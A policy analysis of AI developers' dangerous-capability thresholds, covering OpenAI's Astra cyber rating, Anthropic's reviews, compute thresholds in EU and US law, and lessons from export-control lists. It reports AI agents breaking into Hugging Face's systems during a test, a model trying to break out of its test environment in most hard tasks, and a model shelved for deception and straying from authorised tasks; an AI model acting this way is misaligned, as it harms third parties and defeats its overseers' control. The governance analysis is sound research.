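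Anthropic has voluntarily arranged several reviews. METR (2026) examined the February report's section on automated research and agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Three METR researchers reviewed the August report's section on misaligned AI. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes their work as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, though it removed nothing. GAO, by contrast, did not need the Pentagon's approval for its conclusions about the list of militarily critical technologies.

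METR's larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It discloses that Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, but they are also commercially valuable to Anthropic, which decides what to withhold. METR could still publish its main conclusions, including its disagreement with Anthropic about July.

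Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since set out a plan for closer access, which would place evaluators from several organisations inside the company and let them see about as much as its own risk-assessment staff. If they can publish freely, they will be better placed than GAO's auditors were to find out whether a list affects decisions, because they can watch the decisions being made.

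### OpenAI's Astra model

OpenAI had a serious accident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents taking part in one of its cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not find out until a week later. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Astra had not been involved in the accident. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected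 target when given only a broad goal.

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI had promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August it paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet new, stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra in which the model could take actions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

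On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped one stage of training its latest models for two weeks, that many Astra tasks were still paused, and that its largest planned training run was on hold. The new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. If the system detected a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff were expected to stop the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

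OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI planned to give access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers, then to more people working on defence. It also warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

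Going from "cannot rule out" to a firm rating took 25 days, while Anthropic had still not settled its biological question after nine months. Cybersecurity is easier to test, because a tester can let a model attack an isolated copy of real software and see whether it gets in. Nobody can safely test a biological weapon in the same way, so a laboratory trial has to use a substitute for the real task.

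OpenAI's threshold clearly affected its decisions. The possible Critical rating led directly to the August requirement to monitor all of Astra's actions and to the strictest security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public example of a leading AI company slowing a model because of its cyber abilities. The two-week training pause is weaker evidence of the threshold's effect, because it came after the break-in and OpenAI might have paused without any list.

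It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. It arguably did, because the promise applied only until the company had specified adequate safeguards, and it let work on Astra continue only under the new requirements. But OpenAI wrote those requirements after it already had the model, more than two and a half years after it first published a Critical level, and it judged for itself whether they were sufficient. Few export licensing officers would be reassured by a control that the exporter wrote in the same month it wanted to ship the goods.

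The Critical threshold triggered safeguards too late to guard against accidents during testing. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High, and the 2025 framework required safeguards at that level before release but not during development. Yet Sol helped break into another company during an internal test. OpenAI believes the safeguards already on its public products would have prevented this, which suggests it had the right tools but was not required to use them internally. Critics of the 2023 framework had warned that its Critical levels were too high, though they were mainly worried about larger disasters. The rating of the unreleased model is not public, so it is possible that one of the two models should have counted as Critical.

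OpenAI's tests suggested that Astra was safer than Sol in this respect. The company gave both models very hard or impossible tasks from the original test and watched whether they would try to break into the surrounding systems instead. With the usual safeguards off, Sol tried in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Other safeguards would have to catch the rest. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the extra safety work covered both malicious users and a model acting on its own.

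The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not do as well. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) reported on 28 September that OpenAI had cancelled the model's planned October release. Saachi Jain, who leads safety work at the company, said it had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

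This decision was more drastic than the August delays. No capability threshold directly required it, because the problem was GPT-6.1's behaviour rather than its capabilities. But OpenAI had written in September that a model with Astra's cyber abilities needed a very high standard of alignment, so the Critical rating may have raised the standard that GPT-6.1 failed to meet. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

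### The UK network test of December 2026

Until December 2026, the public evidence for the Critical rating came mainly from OpenAI. On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network and the hardest of the institute's cyber tests. Its designers protected it well and did not deliberately plant a way in.

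Both Astra models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, and did original security research in the process. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 per run. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended test network until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did in April.

The models faced easier conditions than they would in a real attack. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. A real company might notice an intruder and respond before the attack was complete. The result also doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do, because the customer would have to get past the safeguards first.

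The institute concluded that the test supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The test fits the second part of OpenAI's definition fairly well, since the models attacked a well-protected target on their own, although their extra access weakens the match. It can't establish the first part, which concerns flaws in many real systems, because it used a single simulated network. The test also separated the two models that OpenAI had rated Critical from Sol, which it had rated High, so it is more help in deciding where to draw the line than a test that every recent model passed.

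The institute published its test results three months after OpenAI made its own decision about Astra's safeguards, and after GPT-6.2 Astra came out. The test could therefore confirm the rating but came too late to affect either decision.

### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written clauses for the case where a competitor builds an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. Williams and Freund traced how Anthropic's clause changed, and OpenAI included one in its April 2025 framework.

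| Policy | When the company may use weaker safeguards | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent | Anthropic consults government authorities first and presents its case publicly as far as possible |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A competitor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic makes a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate the danger |
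| OpenAI, 2025 | A competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI confirms this rigorously, admits the change publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No exception needed, because the stricter measures are only recommendations | Anthropic promises to do more if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead |

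The argument for such a clause is that a careful company's restraint achieves little if a criminal can use a rival's model instead. Export officials reasoned similarly when they raised the computer-speed limit to match what foreign buyers could already get elsewhere. The danger is that each company will use the others' weaker safeguards to justify weakening its own. OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than the competitor limits how far it can lower its standards, but two companies with this rule could still take turns lowering theirs if each misjudged the other.

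OpenAI's clause remains untested because the company did not invoke it in any of its three announcements about Astra. OpenAI had little reason to, since it considered its safeguards good enough.

Anthropic's 2026 policy starts with the measures the company can manage alone, whereas the old one started with strict safeguards that it could relax if a rival was careless. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, it promises to delay its own until it can argue convincingly that the risk is contained. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and its own are worse. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

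These promises became more relevant in November, when Anthropic declared the automated-research threshold met. But they depend on what the company knows about its competitors, and Anthropic admits that it will often know too little. If one serious competitor keeps its safety measures secret, Anthropic will probably lack strong evidence that all its serious competitors are careful. If that competitor may also be close to building a similar model, Anthropic can't be sure that it has a clear lead. Neither promise would then require a delay, though the company says it could still choose to pause.

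## Dangerous AI capabilities and computing thresholds in law, 2023 to 2026

Safety frameworks had no legal force until lawmakers began to base rules on them. Companies that follow the European Union's code of practice set thresholds for each of the four dangers it lists. California and New York require large AI developers to publish a framework and follow it. These rules identify the most advanced models mainly by training compute, so lawmakers also had to set a compute threshold.

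### The four risks in the European code

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They have to assess and reduce that risk, but the Act gives little detail on how. To supply that detail, independent experts chosen by the European Commission consulted companies, academics and campaign groups and wrote a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that don't sign the code have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

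The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. But each developer defines its own capability tiers for each risk and decides how much risk is acceptable.

Manipulation was the contentious capability. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its list three months before the code came out, and Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" two months after it. Google DeepMind attributed the addition to its own research, but the timing and the use of the code's term suggest that the code had some influence.

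### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI responded to the new rules by writing the *Frontier Governance Framework* to accompany its Preparedness Framework. The new document is both the framework that California requires and the public summary that the European code calls for. It includes dangers for which the Preparedness Framework has no thresholds.

| Danger | European code | California's SB 53 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
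| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Named | Named | Thresholds | Three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Named | Named | Research only | Named, but no tiers of their own |
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named, if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Thresholds | Three tiers |
| Loss of control | Named | Named, as evading the control of a developer or user | Thresholds for self-improvement; research on the rest | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
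| Manipulation | Named | Absent | Absent | Named, but no tiers |

The new rules seem to have changed most on loss of control. The Preparedness Framework mostly promises research on it, while the newer document describes levels of ability. A model reaches the second tier if it does complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At the third tier, it outperforms leading experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is escaping human control.

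OpenAI did much less about manipulation. European regulators got it to put manipulation back on a list, but so far the entry contains only a heading and a plan for more research. Without a threshold, it can't trigger any action. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is a better way to deal with influence campaigns than testing a model beforehand. This argument has some merit, because a campaign depends on how many accounts somebody runs and whom they reach, which a laboratory test wouldn't show.

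The two documents also define severe harm differently. The Preparedness Framework sets the bar at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the newer document sets it at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The second biological tier is still almost word for word the old High level, and the third cyber tier is the old Critical level, so OpenAI cut the dollar figure by a factor of at least a hundred without moving those capability thresholds.

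The newer framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released. It applies to internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. This limit matters because the Hugging Face break-in began during an internal test.

### What California and New York leave to developers

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom wanted regulation based on evidence about how AI was developing, and a working group of experts then recommended how to proceed. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which is narrower and less demanding than SB 1047.

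SB 53 requires developers to consider the risk of a catastrophe, which it defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. To qualify, the incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack in which a criminal directed the model step by step could therefore fall outside the definition, although the European code covers that risk.

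The developer decides nearly everything else, but it has to say how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it tests for those capabilities and which safeguards it will use. An analysis for a California Assembly committee noted that the bill set no particular standards and required developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

The state's attorney general can now seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a developer that breaks its own published framework. For the smallest company subject to the full rules, with revenue just above $500 million, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. A developer can also change its framework, even to raise a threshold just before a model reaches it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

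The bill was stronger in the summer of 2025. In July, a California Assembly committee added a requirement that developers include capability thresholds in their safety protocols and disclose when a model exceeded them. By September, according to the California Assembly (2025) analysis, legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They had dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, folded the definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk" and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered.

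This is fairly good evidence that opponents shaped the law, and the analysis gives no new technical facts as a reason for these changes. But legislators had just seen Newsom veto a stronger bill, so they may have given up the audits to get any bill signed.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. As in California, developers write their own thresholds and safeguards, while the statute defines which companies it covers and what counts as a catastrophe. New York gives a developer 72 hours to report a safety incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, whereas California usually allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

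California may soon take over some decisions it had left to companies. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), an announcement of 18 November, presents recommendations for the state to write baseline safety standards and require independent testing both during training and before release. The state could also order a dangerous model shut down and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The Legislature would have to turn these proposals into law.

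### Who can change the computing thresholds

An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training an advanced model takes so many operations that lawmakers write their thresholds as powers of ten. California's threshold, 10^26, is ten times the EU's 10^25.

| Rule | Figure | Who can change it | What has happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA | The Secretary of Commerce | Commerce proposed a rule with the same main figure in 2024, but the president revoked the order in January 2025 |
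| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | The European Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member states object | The Commission kept the figure in its July 2025 guidelines |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | The Legislature, on the advice of the state's Department of Technology | The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027 |

The executive order required developers above its threshold to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. It lasted less than fifteen months, but CSIS traces the high compute thresholds in later American bills to it. California therefore has a figure that was meant to apply only until the Commerce Department came up with something better.

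The European threshold is more flexible than California's. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can try to persuade the Commission that it doesn't. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities are comparable. California has no such procedure, so a model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer is not a "frontier model", regardless of its abilities.

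The California Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year, but it can only send recommendations to the Legislature. Under the law, it should consider thresholds used elsewhere, listen to interested parties, and prefer definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. Those three qualities resemble the ones export officials wanted in a measure of computer speed. None of the considerations concerns how well compute predicts danger.

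### Most Claude models fall below California's line

When SB 53 passed, lawyers expected its threshold to cover too many companies. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned of "scope creep" as better chips and higher investment pushed more models over 10^26 operations.

Anthropic's figures suggest the opposite problem. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many had used considerably fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum discussion of the disclosure, reports that an Anthropic employee clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. California's definition also counts that stage, so the two figures are comparable.

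Vladimir Nesov replied in the same discussion that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10^26 operations. If Anthropic has started training even one model designed to exceed that threshold, it counts as a frontier developer and, given its revenue, must publish a framework. But some duties apply to each model separately. According to the National Law Review, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Anthropic could therefore release a model that was among the best in the world but had used only 8 × 10^25 operations, and California would not require a report on it, even though the model would be well above the European threshold. Anthropic publishes safety documents for its models anyway, but a less careful company might not.

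The disclosure also gives reason to doubt that outsiders can verify the measure. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude had typically been too high. Nesov had guessed that some of the Opus models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and now thinks that several of them probably fell below 10^26. A regulator with access to the company's records could verify the measure more reliably. The department's call for public input on the definitions had closed on 1 June, six months before Anthropic released this information.

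### What efficiency does to a fixed line

Suppose that a model needs 10^26 operations today to reach some dangerous ability, and that algorithms become six times as efficient each year. After one year, a developer needs a sixth as much compute to reach the same ability. After two years it needs a sixth of that, or one thirty-sixth of the original amount:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 6) ≈ 2.8 × 10^24

A developer could then train an equally capable model with about 97 percent less compute. That model would be far below California's threshold and also below the EU's, which is ten times lower. At this rate, efficiency gains would offset the tenfold difference in only about fifteen months.

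The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. At Anthropic's estimate of 2.8-fold a year, the factor over two years is about 7.8, and the model would need 1.3 × 10^25 operations, just above the European threshold. Including the threefold annual gain from later training raises the factor to about 71 and puts the model well below both thresholds.

Some new techniques, however, save a lot of compute in very large training runs and hardly any in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a technique makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient but a run of 10^20 only a tenth more efficient. A company that measures its progress on its largest models may therefore underestimate the compute a smaller developer would need to copy an older model. The factor of 36 is best treated as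 the result if the gains carry over fully to smaller runs.

Even a much smaller factor would mean that a threshold meant to mark a fixed level of ability has to fall over time. The computer-speed limits in export controls rose instead, because officials wanted to stop controlling machines that anyone could buy. California's law could also justify raising its figure as the leading companies spend more on training, because it asks for a definition that applies to models "at the frontier". But a single number can't follow both the leading companies and the dangerous ability, since an ability that was at the frontier two years ago might be just as dangerous now and within reach of many more developers.

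### What developers might measure instead

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed limits on pretraining loss. Each company would promise not to cross a given level until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour to an agreed standard. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and the trend in an index of the models' capabilities, and by offering to work on shared measures. A loss limit might deal with the efficiency problem, since a more efficient algorithm would still show up as a lower loss. But pretraining loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, and Kaplan thought a complete system for pacing AI would have to make up for this and other drawbacks.

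Kaplan's main worry was recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Measuring a single finished model cannot show whether this is happening, because it depends on how the company works. Anthropic has proposed three measures of the company: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well staff oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power among uses. It has published a first set of its own figures.

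These measures would still apply to a company that kept every model under 10^26 operations. Compute would remain useful too, since Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A regulator could track how much compute a company devotes to research as a whole, as well as to each model. But all three measures depend on internal records and judgement. Two auditors could agree on the number of operations in a training run, but they might disagree about whether AI or its human supervisor had "performed" a piece of research.

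### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three substantial proposals to regulate frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

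| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy (discussion draft) |
| Safety standards | No binding federal standards | The regulator judges each model before release | The government sets standards that models must meet |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
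| What can follow | The government blocks a dangerous model | The developer cannot release a model without approval | The government blocks a release or limits the growth of capabilities; developers are liable for unintended actions that harm others |

The FRONTIER Act gives companies the most freedom to define danger. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original July version, which required developers to have risk-management frameworks and independent audits, with duties that varied by developer size. Trahan's revision still has no binding safety standards, so a developer's own framework would probably remain the starting point, and the developer would update it.

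MONITOR would require a licence, as export controls do. A regulator that approves each release can raise its requirements as models improve, without waiting for a list to be amended. Companies would find it harder to predict what the regulator will accept, unless it publishes its criteria. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach permanent.

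The SAFE AI Act would give companies the least say in defining danger, because the government would write the standards and presumably revise them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office within the Commerce Department, could also limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow or what inputs they use in development, and could require set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the Center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Restricting inputs would avoid some of the difficulty Anthropic had in deciding whether its models had crossed a threshold, because inputs are easier to measure than capabilities.

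Anthropic had also drafted a federal bill and had been circulating it to lawmakers, Hashim (2026) reported in October in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Politico then published the draft. Hashim judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic has an interest in the wording of a law it would have to obey, so this was an attempt at regulatory capture. There is little sign that the attempt succeeded, since the later proposals from Schiff and Beyer are the strongest so far.

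### A fixed line or delegated updating

The main argument for writing a number into a statute is that people can rely on it. A developer can work out before a training run whether the law will apply, and a court can check the answer. Elected legislators can change the number only by a public vote, whereas an agency with the power to change it can face private pressure from companies, as Commerce did when it raised the computer-speed limit on the basis of an industry letter. If states use the same number, developers can also comply with several states' laws more easily. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues for a common definition of the frontier, and mentions a Michigan bill that covers companies based on how much they spend rather than how much compute they use.

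Basing the threshold on spending instead wouldn't solve the problem, because more efficient algorithms also make an equally capable model cheaper to train. Any fixed threshold for an input will stop tracking capability as methods improve, and legislatures are slow to update it. If California's Department of Technology recommends a new figure in January 2027, lawmakers will still have to pass a bill. At the sixfold rate, each year they take will make the threshold wrong by another factor of six.

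California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have set an initial compute threshold and then let a state agency write a new one. The original definition would have stayed in force if the agency failed to act by January 2027, so a delay would not have left the state without a rule. The EU has gone further by letting the Commission designate individual models below its threshold. That seems better for a proxy as unreliable as compute, because a regulator can correct an obvious mistake without first agreeing on a new threshold for everyone. But it works only if the regulator learns about the model, and a company below the threshold has to report less.

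A separate argument concerns whether officials should define the dangers themselves. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a response to a dilemma in which governments may lock in ineffective rules by acting too early or leave people exposed by waiting. Under SB 53, companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and the government checks their claims. Eight days after that report came out, Newsom proposed in his announcement that the state write the baseline standards instead.

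The two approaches can be combined, with officials setting a minimum and companies working out the details. But officials would need enough staff, access and time to keep the minimum current. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. If efficiency improved sixfold a year in the meantime, a compute threshold written into the bill would be about 15 times too high when it took effect.

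## Which lessons carry over to lists of dangerous AI capabilities

Companies and officials who write AI thresholds face many of the problems that compilers of national technology lists faced. But most of the pressure on threshold writers comes from the opposite direction, so some of the old remedies have to change.

### How far the comparison holds

A Pentagon working group had to decide how powerful a laser must be to count as militarily critical, much as an AI developer has to decide how much help with making a virus is too much. In both cases the technology also has good uses, and the experts have mostly not seen the harmful uses they are judging. The thresholds they set can go out of date quickly. The Pentagon still had the wrong figure for microprocessors after ten years. AI models first beat the UK AI Security Institute's weakly defended test network in April 2026, and by December they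 had beaten its hardest one.

Both kinds of list also depend on information from companies. NNCTA's *Cross-Cutting Lessons from the Five Pilot Areas* explains that scientists publish most of their discoveries, while companies hold most of the data on developing, producing and using a technology. A government may be unable to make companies share this data, or to check it if they do.

National lists mostly served to gain or keep an advantage over rivals. An advantage ends when the rival catches up, which is why the National Academies could suggest dropping products from export control eight years after their first sale. But a model that can help a novice make a nerve agent is still dangerous when two other companies already sell models that can do the same. An AI threshold should therefore stay in force until somebody makes a case for removing it, unlike the invented entry for thermal cameras,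 which lapsed unless a minister renewed it.

The people who shaped the Pentagon's list usually gained by adding to it, and it grew from less than three pages to more than 700. An AI developer that adds a threshold, by contrast, takes on a burden, so the likely problems are missing entries and thresholds that are too high. The closest precedent is the computer-speed limit, because exporters wanted their products left out and officials raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS based on a wrong sales forecast. The few companies that build the most capable AI models can coordinate more easily than the scattered machine-tool makers of the 1980s could.

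People who write lists of dangerous AI capabilities have one advantage over those who write critical-technology lists, because they can test for many of the things they list. No experiment could show whether "energy technologies" were critical. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that a threshold be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict on a model. Companies are still far from meeting this standard. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), researchers compared model reports with standard criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests and found that no report met them all. The paper's own method fixes the attacker's skills and resources in advance, so that results from different companies are easier to compare.

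### What a capability test leaves out

Even a perfect test of capability would not measure risk. In some industries, regulators limit the risk itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant each year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use a model's capabilities as a proxy for risk, and their frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical limits on risk, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

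A model could have the same score in a laboratory test but cause different amounts of harm, depending on how many people misuse it and how well their targets are defended. Suppose that 200 gangs a year attack hospital networks, and that a new model raises their success rate from 5 to 10 percent. The model causes ten extra break-ins a year. If hospitals improve their defences and both rates halve, it causes five. If another 200 gangs take up hacking because the model has made it easier, it causes more than ten.

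*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) therefore recommends building thresholds from several measurable probabilities and connecting them to actual harms. A Bayesian network can combine these probabilities in a diagram of linked events, where the chance of each event depends on the ones leading to it.

Many of the numbers would be guesses at first, so a capability threshold is still a reasonable substitute if the people who set it record their assumptions about attackers and defences, and revise it when those assumptions no longer hold. Officials never did this properly for thresholds based on computer speed.

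Developers also measure added risk against different baselines, such as human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's. Comparing new products with existing ones can keep safety standards from falling. European transport rules, for example, require a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing one. AI companies often allow each new model to be slightly riskier instead, and over many models these increases accumulate, which is known as risk creep.

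### A user, an action and published reasons

The officials who were supposed to use the Pentagon's list had other sources and no particular reason to consult it. Some members of NNCTA still favoured annual technology lists, but NNCTA thought such lists would be credible only if they came with evidence and specific policy actions. Whoever sets an AI threshold likewise needs to name the person who must act when a model crosses it and specify what that person must do.

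In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn mainly from other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. Ten companies got at least half marks for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but only Microsoft explicitly made designated executives responsible for managing the risks. Google DeepMind named three councils in one version of its framework, then replaced their names in the next version with "appropriate governance function".

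The low scores partly reflect the choice of marking scheme, which one of the paper's authors helped devise. A company may also do more in practice than it promises. The comparison between companies is more informative. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Much of the improvement would therefore require no new research.

A company can easily name a person and an action for a threshold while its models are far below it. Once a model gets close, the company has a reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed the threshold, because crossing it would require the action.

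Authors also need to publish their criteria for adding and removing entries and show how they applied them. The 1991 White House panel published ten criteria without explaining how each technology met them. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it introduced five tests for listing a danger and removed persuasion without going through them. A sentence or two on each test would have been enough.

Readers also need to know what has changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of AI companies' frameworks and examined whether the company's own account of a revision was enough to inform readers of each important change. In 64 percent of cases, the account did not identify the change and its direction. In 30 percent, it did not even mention the general kind of commitment involved. Companies also replaced nine files with altered text under the same web address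 or version label.

Three-quarters of the changes Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Companies did not identify 70 percent of the weakenings, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings. If staff were merely forgetting to mention changes, they should omit strengthenings about as often. But a language model did the first round of coding, and no human other than Zhu checked it independently. Zhu also counted commitments as weakened if they had become stronger in some ways and weaker in others, which inflates the three-quarters figure.

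Zhu argues that the law should require an itemised list of changes. California and the European Union require an explanation of a revision, but a company can explain why it revised a document without listing every change. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy with every revision since version 2.2. The copy for version 3.1 showed all five important changes from version 3.0, two of which would have been unclear from the change notes alone. xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions. Stelling and colleagues report that one of them changed many promises from "would" to "may".

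A marked-up copy takes almost no work to produce. But a legal duty to list every change might lead a company to avoid it by writing a vaguer framework, with fewer commitments that could later change.

### Keeping the list current

The Pentagon's fixed schedule and the event-driven Munitions List had opposite weaknesses, so a list needs both a review date and a set of events that trigger an earlier review. For AI, these events could include a serious accident, a successful attack that experts had thought impossible, or a test that every new model passes.

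Some companies already have both time-based and performance-based triggers for testing their models. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promised to test every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. The wording of the thresholds also needs review. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, says thresholds will likely change through regular reassessment, because nobody can yet tell which safeguards will suit capabilities far beyond today's.

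Anthropic revises its policy often, and published five versions between February and July 2026. The concern is that a company will loosen a threshold just as a model approaches it. One answer would be to let a company tighten a threshold immediately but make it wait, say, 90 days to loosen one. Any model already in training would be judged by the old wording.

The six-month wait that Congress imposed on changes to computer export controls encouraged officials to act on forecasts, and an AI company facing a similar wait might loosen its thresholds early, just in case. The wait would also delay good corrections, such as raising a threshold that had turned out to catch harmless models.

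### Reviewers, money and authors

The Pentagon treated a reviewer's silence as agreement after 30 days, and many of its reviewers lacked the expertise to disagree. An AI company could instead withhold approval until the reviewer signs a statement of what they checked, what they could not check, and whether the conclusion holds.

METR's reviews for Anthropic come fairly close to this. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave METR a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each conclusion that depended on evidence the public could not see. But Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve frameworks promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. G42, an Emirati company, promised annual outside audits of whether it followed its framework. Anthropic's regular outside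 review covers whether the company followed its procedures, but a safeguard could fail even if the company followed all of them.

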